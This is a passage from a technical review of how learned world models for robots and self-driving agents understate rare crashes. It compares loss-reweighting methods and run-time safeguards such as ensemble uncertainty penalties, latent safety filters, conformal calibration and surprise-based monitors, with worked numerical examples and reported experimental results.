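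Even there, error is only loosely related to success. One variant had a slightly lower error (0.0318) than the original LeWorldModel on the same test but succeeded in only 53% of episodes, 31 percentage points below the original. Each model has its own latent space, so the errors are not strictly comparable, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss.

Frequent replanning also limits the damage. If a car drifts 10 centimetres from its predicted path, the next image shows the drift and the planner starts again from the true position. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) measured the benefit by letting planners plan only once per episode. Success fell in every comparison. With JEPA-WM and a wide search, it fell by 13.9 points on two navigation tasks but by only 0.7 on PushT. When both versions could evaluate the same total number of plans on PushT, a single thorough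 search succeeded in 70 of 144 episodes, compared with 52 for repeated smaller searches.

Replanning from a new image can correct an error only if the agent can still act, and after a crash it can't. Replanning also repeats the original mistake, because each new search uses the same model and picks the fast action again. After 10,000 such decisions, the probability of at least one crash is 63%.

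## Changing the training loss to favour rare or costly outcomes

In the running example, misjudging the crash lowers the agent's payoff by 9 per decision but adds only 0.00036 nats to the world model's loss. Changing the loss so that the crash counts for more usually changes which model has the lowest loss, and that model often gives the crash the wrong probability.

### Weighting examples

If developers multiply the loss on every recorded crash by $w$, the best model's predicted odds of a crash are also multiplied by $w$, just as they would be if the dataset kept crashes at $w$ times the rate of safe endings. With $w = 100$ and a true crash probability of 1 in 10,000, the model predicts a probability of about 1%. Dividing the predicted odds by $w$ recovers the true odds. Without this correction, a planner would not choose the fast action even on a road where the probability of a crash is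 1 in 1,000,000 and the fast action is the better choice.

In return, errors in a rare event's probability add much more to the loss. If the model's corrected probability is still 100 times too low, the penalty is 0.036 nats per decision, about 100 times the unweighted penalty. The weight also halves how much reconstruction must improve for the latent to mark a rare event, from 9.2 to 4.6 nats, because the prior now gives the event a probability of about 1 in 100 per decision.

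A model that generates outcomes gives no explicit probability for the planner to correct, so the planner has to weight the samples instead. It gives each simulated crash a weight of $p/q$, about 0.01, and each safe outcome a weight of $(1-p)/(1-q)$, about 1.01, and multiplies the weights over a rollout. This requires a way to recognise crashes in the latent state, but it reduces the number of samples needed to estimate risk. The standard deviation of the cost in one simulated decision falls from 1,000 to 100, so distinguishing the fast action's true value of 0 from the cautious action's 9 takes about 490 simulated decisions instead of 49,000.

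The distortion arises only when the weight depends on the outcome. If developers give every decision on ice a weight of 100, whether or not it ends in a crash, the best model still predicts the correct crash probability on ice. But most of the extra weight then goes to decisions that do not end in a crash.

Large weights also make training noisier. The effective number of examples is $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$. For 100,000 decisions with 10 crashes, it is about 51,000 at a crash weight of 100, 1,200 at 1,000 and 40 at 10,000. If all examples have gradients of similar size, the variance of the average gradient rises by factors of about 2, 83 and 2,500. Drawing crashes more often, instead of weighting them, makes batches more alike. If crashes are drawn 100 times as often, a batch of 2,500 decisions contains about 25, all drawn from the same 10 crashes. With a weight of 100 instead, about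 one batch in four contains a crash.

### A driving policy with weighted manoeuvres

*RedLight-VLA* (Sai Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tests such weights on a driving policy. The policy learns to predict the car's path by imitating recorded drivers, so it is not a world model, but its loss has the same imbalance. Hard braking occurs in about 1.5% of frames and pulling away from a standstill in about 2.8%.

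Each frame's weight depends on what the driver did next. Braking harder than 3 m/s², for example, raises the weight. If several braking rules apply, the largest weight is used. This is multiplied by a similar weight for acceleration, and the product is capped at 15. The weights are then divided by their average, which keeps the overall size of the loss constant and so avoids changing the learning rate. If hard braking had a weight of 15 and everything else a weight of 1, hard braking's share of the total weight would rise from 1.5% to 19%, and each ordinary frame would count 0.83 times as much as before.

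They also trained some versions to report the state of the traffic light and the position of the stop line:

| Version | Path error near lights, 3 s | Path error elsewhere, 3 s | Red-light overshoots | False stops at green | Speed error at stop line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.274 m | 0.268 m | 7.3% | 3.2% | 0.816 m/s |
| Weights only | 0.264 m | 0.259 m | not tested | not tested | not tested |
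| Traffic-light task only | 0.255 m | 0.252 m | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.773 m/s |
| Both | 0.247 m | 0.241 m | 6.8% | 3.9% | 0.712 m/s |

The weights improved the predicted paths, but adding them to the traffic-light task did not reduce red-light overshoots any further. The extra false stops were slightly more common without the weights, so the weights cannot be the main cause, even though one would expect overweighting braking to produce such stops. Sai Sudhakar and colleagues give no uncertainty ranges, and they tested on recorded drives, where the policy's mistakes could not affect what happened next.

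### Weighting by the size of the loss

Developers who cannot list the rare events in advance can put more weight on whichever examples the model predicts worst. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, replace the average of the losses $\ell_i$ with

$$\frac{1}{t}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t\ell_i}\Big).$$

As $t$ approaches zero, this loss becomes the ordinary average. A large positive $t$ makes the worst examples dominate, while a negative $t$ reduces their influence.

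A CVaR loss averages only the worst fraction of the prediction losses, such as the worst 5%, whereas a planner's CVaR is computed over the costs of outcomes. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the largest average loss that any permitted reweighting of the data can produce. Averaging the worst 5% of losses is equivalent to DRO with each example's weight limited to 20 times its normal value, and the same limit applies to a planner's CVaR. If the limit is instead on KL divergence, the worst-case weights are proportional to $e^{t\ell}$, as in tilting. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, 2021) explores these connections.

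All three distort probabilities. When $\ell = -\ln q$, the tilted loss gives an outcome of probability $q$ a weight of $q^{-t}$, and with enough data and capacity the best model satisfies

$$q \propto p^{1/(1+t)}.$$

At $t = 1$, the crash again gets a probability of about 1%. Raising the predicted probabilities to the power $1+t$ and rescaling them to sum to one corrects this. The tilt also makes tails heavier. If the probability of exceeding $x$ falls as $x^{-3}$, the density falls as $x^{-4}$. At $t = 1$, the tilt takes the square root of the density, giving a density that falls as $x^{-2}$. The probability of exceeding $x$ then falls only as $x^{-1}$, and the mean is infinite. If the crash and a safe outcome are the only possibilities, a CVaR loss over the worst 5% gives the crash a probability of 1 in 500.

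A more serious problem is that a high loss does not always indicate a rare or harmful event. The expected log-loss equals the entropy of the true distribution plus the KL divergence from the truth to the model, and training can reduce only the KL part. Suppose rain that no model could predict changes every colour value in an image by about 0.1. With PlaNet's decoder, this adds about 61 nats to the loss on that image. A crash to which the model assigns a probability of one in a million adds only 13.8 nats. If 5% of images contain such rain, a CVaR loss over the 5% of images with the highest loss trains the model only on the rainy images.

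Li and colleagues use positive tilts to help with neglected groups and negative tilts to protect against outliers. Choosing between them therefore requires knowing whether the badly predicted examples are crashes or noise. A better signal than the size of the loss might be how much the loss on an example falls with further training, which PROWL includes in its score.

### Tighter variational bounds

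In a variational model, part of the error on rare events comes from the encoder, and a tighter bound can reduce that part. The importance-weighted bound draws $K$ latents from the encoder instead of one and averages the likelihood ratios inside the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_K = \mathbb{E}_{s_1,\dots,s_K \sim q}\Big[\ln \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p(o, s_k)}{q(s_k \mid o)}\Big].$$

With $K = 1$ this is the ELBO. It never decreases as $K$ grows and, under mild conditions, it approaches the log-likelihood.

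Suppose only 1 in 100 encoder draws for a crash image lands among the crash latents, and every other draw gives a log ratio 90 nats below the image's log-likelihood. The bound then falls short of the log-likelihood by about 89 nats for $K = 1$, 33 nats for $K = 100$ and less than 0.1 nats for $K = 1{,}000$. Training also improves, because the draws that land among the crash latents provide nearly all of the gradient. The prior can then learn how often crashes happen rather than how often the encoder recognises them. However, the decoder has to evaluate all 1,000 draws.

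The Rényi bound has a parameter $\eta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_\eta = \frac{1}{1-\eta}\,\ln \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\Big(\frac{p(o,s)}{q(s\mid o)}\Big)^{1-\eta}\Big].$$

The variational Rényi bound of order $\eta$ approaches the ELBO as $\eta$ goes to 1 and equals the log-likelihood at $\eta = 0$. Values of $\eta$ between 0 and 1 give a tighter bound than the ELBO. The formula resembles the tilted loss, but it averages over latents for one image, whereas the tilted loss averages over different images.

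Both bounds still average over the data, so the penalty for understating the crash stays as small as before. A decoder with a fixed variance of one still leaves out the small brake light, because the exact likelihood gives the same result. Tighter bounds therefore help when the data contain crashes that the encoder fails to recognise, but they do not give crashes more weight in the loss.

### Weighting errors by their effect on predicted return

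Value-aware training judges predictions by the future reward they imply. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a loss as preserving values instead of predicting every detail of the next observation. Let $V(s')$ be the value of the next state, meaning the expected future reward from there, and let it include the penalty for a crash. A common form of the loss is

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[V(\hat s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[V(s')\big]\Big)^2,$$

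where $\hat P$ is the model and $P$ the real environment. Models with zero loss are called value-equivalent. For the fast action, the faulty model's error of 9.9 gives a loss of 98, while a misdrawn cloud that does not affect future reward adds nothing.

However, a lower value error does not guarantee a better decision. A model that estimates the probability of the crash at 1 in 100 has a loss of about 980,000, but it leads to the right choice and the other model does not.

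The loss also needs a value function before training has produced a good one. The original version minimised the error under the worst possible value function, which Wei and colleagues describe as a challenging optimisation problem. Later versions use the current estimate of the value function, and MuZero, an agent that learned to play Go, chess and shogi, uses a related loss. If the model predicts a state unlike any in the data, the value estimate for that state may be badly wrong, and training on it can make the model's predictions worse. One remedy that Wei and colleagues review uses only the slope of the value function at the recorded next state, which keeps predictions close to real states.

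Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, found a further problem. Training often compares one next state drawn from the model with one from the data. They proved that the expected loss then includes the variance of the values the model predicts, so it favours models with too little variation. Suppose a crash is worth $C$ less than a safe outcome. With true probability $p$ and model probability $q$, the expected loss is

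$$C^2\,(p + q - 2pq).$$

For any $p$ below one half, the loss is smallest at $q = 0$. A model that never predicts a crash has half the loss of the correct model.

Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing at least two states from the model and subtracting an estimate of the variance. The correction works on average, but if the probability of a crash is 1 in 10,000, only about one pair of states in 5,000 includes a crash. On simulated humanoid robots, the correction clearly helped a MuZero-style loss that trains the model and the value function together, but it helped less when the loss trained only the model.

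Many value-aware agents avoid the variance problem by using a deterministic model. Voelcker and colleagues proved that, under continuity assumptions, such a model can match the expected values of a random environment. For the fast action, it could always predict a state worth 0 that is neither a crash nor an ordinary drive. An agent can use this model to maximise expected reward, but the model isn't enough to limit risk.

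Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove that matching expected values guarantees optimal plans only when the objective depends solely on the mean return. In their example, an action's return is spread evenly between −2 and 2, but a value-equivalent model always predicts 0. A CVaR planner using that model would calculate no risk for the action. Matching the entire distribution of returns is sufficient for any risk measure but intractable, so they propose matching statistics of the distribution chosen to suit the risk measure.

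Value-aware training also depends on the value function already being low for crashes. If $V$ assigns a wrecked car the same value as any other car, $C$ is zero and the loss is zero for every $q$. This problem can persist when an agent learns $V$ in imagination, because its model rarely generates crashes. $V$ then remains inaccurate for them, and the loss does not train the model to generate more.

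### Training the model and the policy together

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, trained the model and the policy to maximise the same lower bound on the logarithm of expected return. They derived it in the same way as the ELBO, with the trajectory as the latent variable and its return as the probability of success. The policy acts inside the model $q$ and receives a modified reward, which up to a constant is

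$$\tilde r = (1-\gamma)\ln r(s,a) + \ln\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{q(s'\mid s,a)}.$$

A classifier that distinguishes real transitions from generated ones estimates the ratio. The bound is guaranteed only if that classifier is optimal.

Without capacity limits, the model that maximises the bound gives each trajectory a probability proportional to its true probability times its return, so it is optimistic by design. If a trajectory with a crash earns 1% of the usual return, a true crash probability of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1 in 1,000,000. The log-ratio in the reward prevents this optimism from inflating the bound.

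In their robot experiments, however, Eysenbach and colleagues found that the log-ratio discouraged exploration, so they removed it from the policy's reward. The policy then trained on optimistic predictions without the correction. In one task, for example, the model predicted that a puck would drift towards the robot's gripper before any contact. Training this way would be risky in a task with rare crashes, but on these robot tasks the agent matched a standard model-based agent in three locomotion tasks and beat it in four manipulation tasks. Wei and colleagues describe another agent, DAM, that also trains its model to favour high returns. Its developers found that correcting for this in the policy's objective was crucial.

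### Covering distinct futures

Some training methods aim at a different fault, the averaging of several possible futures into one. Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues (2026), in *WIMLE*, use implicit maximum likelihood estimation (IMLE), which has no encoder, KL term or likelihood bound. For each recorded outcome $y$, a generator $g$ produces several candidates from random noise $z_j$, and only the closest one is trained:

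$$\min_{1\le j\le m}\big\|g(s,a,z_j) - y\big\|^2.$$

The value of $m$ is typically 5 to 10. One candidate can show the van pulling out and another can show it waiting, so the generator does not have to output an average of the two.

The resulting frequencies can be badly wrong, though. Suppose the generator produces only crashes and safe outcomes, with a fraction $\rho$ of crashes. The loss is then proportional to $p(1-\rho)^m + (1-p)\rho^m$, which is smallest when

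$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = \Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{1/(m-1)}.$$

With two candidates, $\rho$ equals the true probability. With five candidates, a crash with a true probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear in 9% of samples, and with ten it would appear in 26%. Real training may not reach this optimum, because early in training the candidate closest to a crash is usually a safe outcome.

WIMLE also weights imagined transitions when training the critic. The weight is $1/(\sigma+1)$, where $\sigma$ measures how much the predictions vary across seven models and different noise samples. The weight falls both when the models have too little data to predict the outcome well and when the outcome is random, so risky actions tend to get less weight. Aghabozorgi and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible critic still learns the same values as it would without weighting, because the weight depends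 only on the state and action. With limited capacity or training time, the critic may learn about risky actions less accurately.

WIMLE was tested on 40 simulated control tasks. On HumanoidBench, it solved 8 of 14 tasks, compared with 5 and 4 for two strong agents that do not learn a model. Removing the weights or replacing IMLE with a single Gaussian made learning worse on a humanoid running task. The tests used measurements of the robot's body instead of images, and they did not measure how accurately the model predicted rare outcomes.

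### The trade-off with average accuracy

A model of fixed size may have to give up some average accuracy to represent rare events better. In the earlier example, where 1% of decisions are on ice, ignoring ice adds 0.00046 nats to the average loss. If crashes have a weight of 100, it adds about 0.041 nats. Representing ice would then lower the weighted loss as long as it raised the mean squared error per colour value by less than 0.0000067. For a model that is usually off by 0.05, that is only about 0.3% of the mean squared error. In this example, noise from having few crashes would probably limit the weight before the loss of image quality did.

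The available measurements also suggest that average accuracy need not fall much. In the experiments by Sai Sudhakar and colleagues, the version with both changes had lower path errors than the baseline in 19 of 20 scene categories. Adding the weights to the traffic-light task did slightly raise the error in the predicted distance to the stop line, from 2.45 to 2.63 metres. The neutral world model also kept its video quality on routine driving, although 41% of its training samples showed crashes.

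Changing the loss seems to matter most when the model is small. In the studies that Wei and colleagues review, the value-aware method based on slopes did about as well as maximum likelihood with large networks, but better with fewer layers or irrelevant inputs. Voelcker and colleagues tested restricted models on 1,000 small random problems, and their corrected loss gave the most accurate values except in nearly deterministic environments. Neither result shows how much average accuracy a variational world model loses as the weight on crashes rises. Measuring that would require training models of the same size with different crash weights, then comparing their ELBO on ordinary recordings with their corrected crash probabilities.

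## Using uncertainty estimates and safety filters at run time

Giving recorded crashes more weight does not help with hazards that nobody recorded. Engineers can instead accept that the model will be wrong in some situations, try to detect when it may be wrong, and make the agent act cautiously then. In the running example, the model could still assign the crash a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 without causing harm if another signal kept the planner from choosing the fast action.

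### Penalising disagreement between models

The usual detector is an ensemble, a handful of models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Where data are plentiful, the members' predictions converge. Where data are sparse, each member extrapolates in its own way, so their disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If member $k$ of $K$ predicts a mean $\mu_k$ and a variance $\sigma_k^2$, the variance of the pooled prediction is

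$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. The left-hand sum is the randomness that the members predict in the world itself (aleatoric uncertainty), and the right-hand sum is their disagreement.

MOPO and MOReL, two methods from 2020 for learning a policy from a fixed dataset, use such estimates to make imagined experience pessimistic. MOPO trains the policy on a reduced reward,

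$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $u$ is the estimated uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $u$ is at least as large as the model's true error everywhere and $\lambda$ is large enough, the penalised return is a lower bound on the real one. MOReL uses a threshold instead. When the members disagree by more than the threshold, the imagined trajectory jumps to a final state with a very low reward.

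The lower bound holds only if $u$ is large enough, which an ensemble cannot guarantee. Suppose five models predict crash probabilities spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 in a million. Their values for the fast action have a standard deviation of only 0.035, so $\lambda$ would have to exceed 25 to bring the fast action's predicted value of 9.9 below the cautious action's 9. A penalty that strong would also rule out many harmless actions.

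### Models that agree on the wrong answer

The average squared error of an ensemble's members equals their disagreement (the variance of their predictions) plus the squared error of their mean prediction. At run time the true answer is unknown, so only the disagreement can be measured, and models trained on the same incomplete data tend to share the remaining error. For example, if about 1 in 10,000 episodes ends in a crash but the dataset keeps crashes at a hundredth of the rate of safe endings, every member's estimate of the crash probability converges on about 1 in 1,000,000 as the dataset grows. The members' disagreement then shrinks towards zero even though their estimate is still a hundred times too low.

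Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, deliberately created a case in which ensemble members agree on a wrong prediction. They trained a DreamerV3 world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement was about the same inside the zone as outside it, and it stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. All the members had learned the car's normal speed and predicted it inside the zone too.

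An ensemble's members can also begin to agree again partway through a rollout, even when their predictions are wrong. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained RSSMs on four simulated control tasks and added five small networks that each predicted the next latent. Disagreement among these networks was a good guide to uncertainty about a single step, but not to the error that built up over 50-step rollouts. Rollouts that began in unfamiliar states tended to drift back to latents that were common in training, where the networks agreed again although the real robot would have been in a different state. Berger and colleagues describe their pictures of this drift as qualitative evidence. An ensemble that predicted joint positions and speeds instead of image latents became unstable in unfamiliar states, and its disagreement grew with its error. They also found that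 the RSSM overestimated returns when the familiar region had high rewards, so the drift can make a bad plan's predicted return too high as well as hide its uncertainty.

### An uncertainty penalty in a navigation task

Even an ensemble that correctly identifies unfamiliar situations may not identify dangerous ones. Wang tested this in *Learning from World Feedback*, a July 2026 workshop paper, using a simulated robot that crosses a 10-metre square arena to reach a goal. The arena contains eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones. The robot measures distances with a 32-beam lidar but does not observe how the obstacles move. A collision ends the episode.

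Wang trained four world models on the same 200 episodes: an RSSM trained on the ELBO, a physics formula with a learned correction, a fully learned network, and an ensemble of three corrected physics models. Wang trained the last three to minimise squared prediction error. All four used the same planner, which drew 50 candidate sequences of 10 actions and chose the one predicted to end nearest the goal, with a small penalty for large actions.

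| World model | Squared error, 10 steps ahead | Mean reward | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSSM | 0.720 | −1.97 | 12% |
| Ensemble | 0.898 | −4.49 | 38% |
| Physics with learned correction | 1.176 | −2.54 | 18% |
| Fully learned | 1.470 | −2.15 | 14% |

The three single models earned the same reward to within one unit, according to an equivalence test, although their errors differed by a factor of two. The ensemble had the second-lowest error and did worst, another case of objective mismatch. One unit is a wide margin for judging safety, however. Reaching the goal adds 5 to the reward and a collision subtracts 5, so the mean would fall by only one unit if one episode in ten ended in a collision instead of a success. Training the same architecture on different amounts of data gives clearer evidence of the mismatch. Going from 25 to 400 episodes cut the fully learned model's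 error by a factor of 3.4, but collisions fell only from 16% to 14%.

Wang then held the model and planner fixed and added a risk term with weight $\lambda$ to the planner's cost. The options were the model's uncertainty, a small classifier trained on about 50,000 past steps to predict collisions, the time until the robot would come within 0.4 metres of an obstacle, and the smallest lidar distance along the planned path. Each setting ran on the same 200 episodes:

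| Weight $\lambda$ | Model uncertainty | Collision classifier | Time to collision | Minimum lidar distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

The collision rate rose from 26% to 34% with the uncertainty penalty and fell with each of the other three terms. The evidence for the rise is weaker than the evidence for the reductions. Wang does not test the rise separately, and if the two sets of episodes were independent, the difference would be about 1.75 standard errors. The classifier's advantage over the uncertainty penalty at $\lambda = 5$ is much larger than chance would explain. Wang does not say which world model this comparison used, and its baseline of 26% matches none of the four in the first table.

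This happened because the planner avoided unpredictable places, which were seldom dangerous. The correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11. Near moving obstacles it was −0.06, because the models could predict an obstacle fairly well once the lidar had detected it. The models were least certain in open areas with little data. A planner that avoids such areas can end up in narrow gaps between obstacles, where predictions are good but there is little room for error.

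The better signals have their own requirements. The lidar term compares the planned path with the obstacles' current measured positions, so it needs a sensor that directly detects the hazard, and it treats moving obstacles as fixed for the length of the plan. The classifier needs recorded collisions. These were common in this arena, but if 1 decision in 10,000 ended in a crash, 50,000 examples would contain about five. The comparison reports only collisions, not how often a robot with a strong lidar penalty still reached its goal.

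Wang also tried to repair the model itself by training it to rank action sequences correctly. In one version, the target ranking came from the model's own rollouts, and the model learned to predict the same future for every action. In another, the target came from the real simulator. The prediction error rose from 0.037 to 0.315, and the model still ranked actions wrongly 94% of the time. Wang blames hidden variables, such as the obstacles' motion, which no training objective can reveal. But Wang also argues that hidden variables shift the predicted costs of all candidates by similar amounts, which would leave their ranking intact, so the cause of these ranking errors remains unclear.

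All the collision results come from one simulated arena with lidar readings and partial observability. Wang expects uncertainty penalties to work better where the agent observes the full state and the dynamics are smooth.

### Safety filters in latent space

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) used ensemble disagreement more successfully in UNISafe, a safety filter for robot arms described in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. UNISafe checks each action the robot's task policy proposes and substitutes a safer one when necessary, without changing the policy itself.

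The check relies on reachability analysis, which asks whether the system can still avoid failure from its current state. A car 20 metres from a wall has not crashed, but if it needs 25 metres to stop, it will. Seo and colleagues train a Dreamer-style RSSM on recordings with failure labels, together with a margin function $\ell(z)$ that is negative when the latent $z$ shows a failure. The safety value then satisfies

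$$V(z) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\big\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next latent after action $a$. $V$ is the smallest margin on the way ahead if the robot takes the safest possible actions, so a negative value means that failure is unavoidable. Reinforcement learning inside the world model approximates $V$ and a fallback policy that maximises it. At run time, the filter predicts the latent that the task policy's action would lead to. If its value is at or below a small threshold, the fallback policy takes over.

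A filter built this way inherits the model's mistakes. In one example, the training data never showed a car entering a forbidden region, and the world model predicted that a car driving into it would reappear somewhere safe. UNISafe therefore treats unfamiliar transitions as failures too, by replacing the margin with

$$\min\big\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\big\},$$

where $u$ is the ensemble's disagreement about the transition, $\epsilon$ is a threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Disagreement here is the entropy of the pooled prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions, which removes the randomness on which they agree. Because $V$ takes a minimum over time, one uncertain transition lowers the value of the whole imagined path. A later drift back to familiar latents, as in the rollouts that Berger and colleagues studied, cannot cancel the alarm, provided that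 the ensemble disagreed at some point along the way.

Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives results over 1,000 starting positions. The third row uses the largest variance that any member predicts, which is also MOPO's measure of uncertainty:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Filter active |
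|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and predicted variance | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

A real robot arm playing Jenga replayed 50 action sequences that had previously brought the tower down. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe, compared with 82% with a filter that accounted only for labelled failures.

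The UNISafe filter also did better than a reward penalty for disagreement. In the block task, a policy trained with the penalty failed in 63% of episodes. Adding the filter to the same policy cut failures to 26%, though another 33% of episodes ended unfinished.

These results are compatible with Wang's. UNISafe has a failure classifier as well as an ensemble, so it does not rely on disagreement within the ensemble to recognise familiar dangers. Its advantage also depends on gaps in the data. In a simulated driving task, Seo and colleagues added recordings of random driving, some of which included failures, to 1,000 safe drives. With 50 random drives, UNISafe classified states as safe or unsafe with a balanced accuracy of 0.93, against 0.84 for the filter that did not use disagreement. With 500, both scored 0.97. Disagreement is useful for dangers that look unfamiliar, which may not include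 a van pulling out of a familiar side road.

### What conformal calibration promises

The threshold $\epsilon$ strongly affects the result. In a driving test with no failures in the data, raising $\epsilon$ by 0.3 cut balanced accuracy from 0.94 to 0.71. Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction, which turns any score into a threshold with a known error rate.

The threshold for the block task comes from 100 recorded trajectories that the model had not trained on. Each trajectory's score is the disagreement that only 5% of its steps exceed, and the threshold is the 96th smallest score. If a new trajectory comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 101 scores, so it exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most 5%. This holds for any model and any shape of distribution.

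This guarantee limits how often the filter raises a false alarm by treating a familiar trajectory as unfamiliar, but not how often it misses a hazard. Even a monitor that drew its scores at random would satisfy it. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, also calibrate only on successful runs, so their guarantee has the same limitation.

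Engineers can instead use conformal prediction to construct a set of predictions that contains the true outcome 95% of the time. But that 95% is an average over cases. If a hazard makes up 1% of cases and the set misses it every time, 96% coverage of the remaining cases still gives 95% overall. In the running example, "no crash" is correct for 99.99% of decisions, so a set containing only that prediction would meet the 95% target while missing every crash.

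Calibrating separately for each hazard would remove this loophole, but a 95% guarantee with a finite threshold needs at least 19 examples of each one. For a crash with probability 1 in 10,000 per decision, collecting 19 examples takes 190,000 decisions on average.

Small calibration sets also make the achieved coverage uncertain. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets and new trajectories, so coverage with any one set can differ from the target. For Jenga, Seo and colleagues used 30 calibration trajectories and a 90% target. With sets of that size, coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points.

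Finally, new cases must resemble the calibration data. Ward and colleagues warn that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operators' behaviour can violate this condition. A safety filter can violate it too, because it sends the robot into recovery manoeuvres that the calibration runs may not contain.

Cao and Bansal use adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold after every step and needs no such condition for its long-run error rate. If errors exceed the threshold too often, the threshold rises. With their settings, the share of steps on which the error exceeds the threshold must be within $17/T$ of the 20% target after $T$ steps. They also cap the threshold, which weakens this guarantee. For their real robot over 100 steps, or about seven seconds, their theorem guarantees with 75% probability that the error stays within the threshold on at least 38% of steps. Even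 if that share were much higher, the error could still exceed the threshold when the robot is in danger.

### Warnings from surprise

New observations can sometimes reveal errors that leave the monitor's score unchanged, which calibration cannot detect. A surprise-based monitor compares the next image with the prediction once the image arrives. In an RSSM, a natural measure of surprise is the KL divergence from posterior to prior, which training already computes.

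Cao and Bansal built a safety filter that makes a similar comparison, measuring the distance between the predicted latent and the one inferred from the new image. Recent distances set the radius of a ball around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value inside that ball. When a simulated car entered a slippery zone, the distance jumped, the ball grew, and the filter steered the car away in time. Filters that relied on ensemble disagreement or on the consistency of the safety value failed to steer it away in time.

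The UNISafe experiments also included a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, UNISafe rescued twice as many of the runs that would otherwise have failed as the best competing filter did. It also rescued many runs when the tomato was suddenly jerked from the pan, because the movement itself was unfamiliar.

A warning based on surprise comes only after a prediction has failed, so it is useful only if that happens while there is still time to act. On a slippery road, the car's speed differs from the predicted speed well before the car reaches an obstacle. If a van pulls out unexpectedly, the first surprising image already shows the van. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, so even an immediate alarm comes too late if the van is 20 metres away.

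Processing takes up part of the remaining time. Cao and Bansal's filter needs about 40 milliseconds per step, which fits within their robot's 67-millisecond control interval. Larger models may be too slow, and *Foresight* (2026), which detects robot failures from a pretrained world model's latents, lists latency as a limitation for tasks that require fast reactions. Smoothing adds delay. Ward and colleagues average their scores over 50 samples, with more weight on recent ones. They judge each run by its highest smoothed score, so an alarm counts as a detection even if it sounds after the robot has failed.

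High surprise can also come from either a hazard or a faulty sensor. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use surprise to reject bad data. Their agent keeps the combination of sensors that gives the smallest KL divergence, and in simulated driving it held up better than its competitors as sensors failed. At least one sensor always worked in these tests. With a single camera, the agent can ignore an image that its model reconstructs badly and act on the model's prediction instead. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that an agent cannot know which parts of an observation are noise. In the van example, the camera with the van in view may be the most surprising sensor, and a rule that discards it would leave the planner with a prediction in which the van does not move.

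The KL divergence also depends on what the latent contains. If training has left a small brake light out of the latent, the posterior is the same whether or not the light comes on, so the KL divergence does not change.

### Evidence for a safety argument

An argument that a monitored system is safe has to cover everything between the hazard and the outcome. Let $r_h$ be the rate at which hazard $h$ would cause a crash without the monitor, $m_h$ the probability that the warning is missing or late, and $f_h$ the probability that the fallback fails after a timely warning. The remaining crash rate is

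$$\sum_h r_h\big[m_h + (1-m_h) f_h\big] + c,$$

where $c$ is the rate of crashes caused by unnecessary interventions.

Suppose a system without a monitor crashes once in 10,000 decisions, and 80% of those crashes come from a hazard that a monitor would catch in time 95% of the time. When the monitor catches it, the fallback prevents the crash nine times out of ten. The other 20% come from a hazard that the monitor never detects. If interventions are harmless, the monitor lowers the crash rate to about 1 in 32,000, and even perfect handling of the detectable hazard would only lower it to 1 in 50,000. Now suppose the monitor also raises false alarms on 5% of decisions, and one in 1,000 of the resulting sudden stops causes a crash. The total rises to about 1 in 12,000, which is hardly better than having no monitor.

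Conformal calibration on ordinary runs helps control false alarms, and therefore $c$. Estimating $m_h$ requires tests of the hazard itself, including cases where the scene looks familiar. Bounding a small probability takes many trials. These tests should record how long before the point of no return each warning came. Wang suggests checking a risk signal against recorded outcomes before using it, which is a sensible minimum. The uncertainty signal in the navigation task would have failed Wang's cut-off, because it ranked a collision state above a safe one only 60% of the time.

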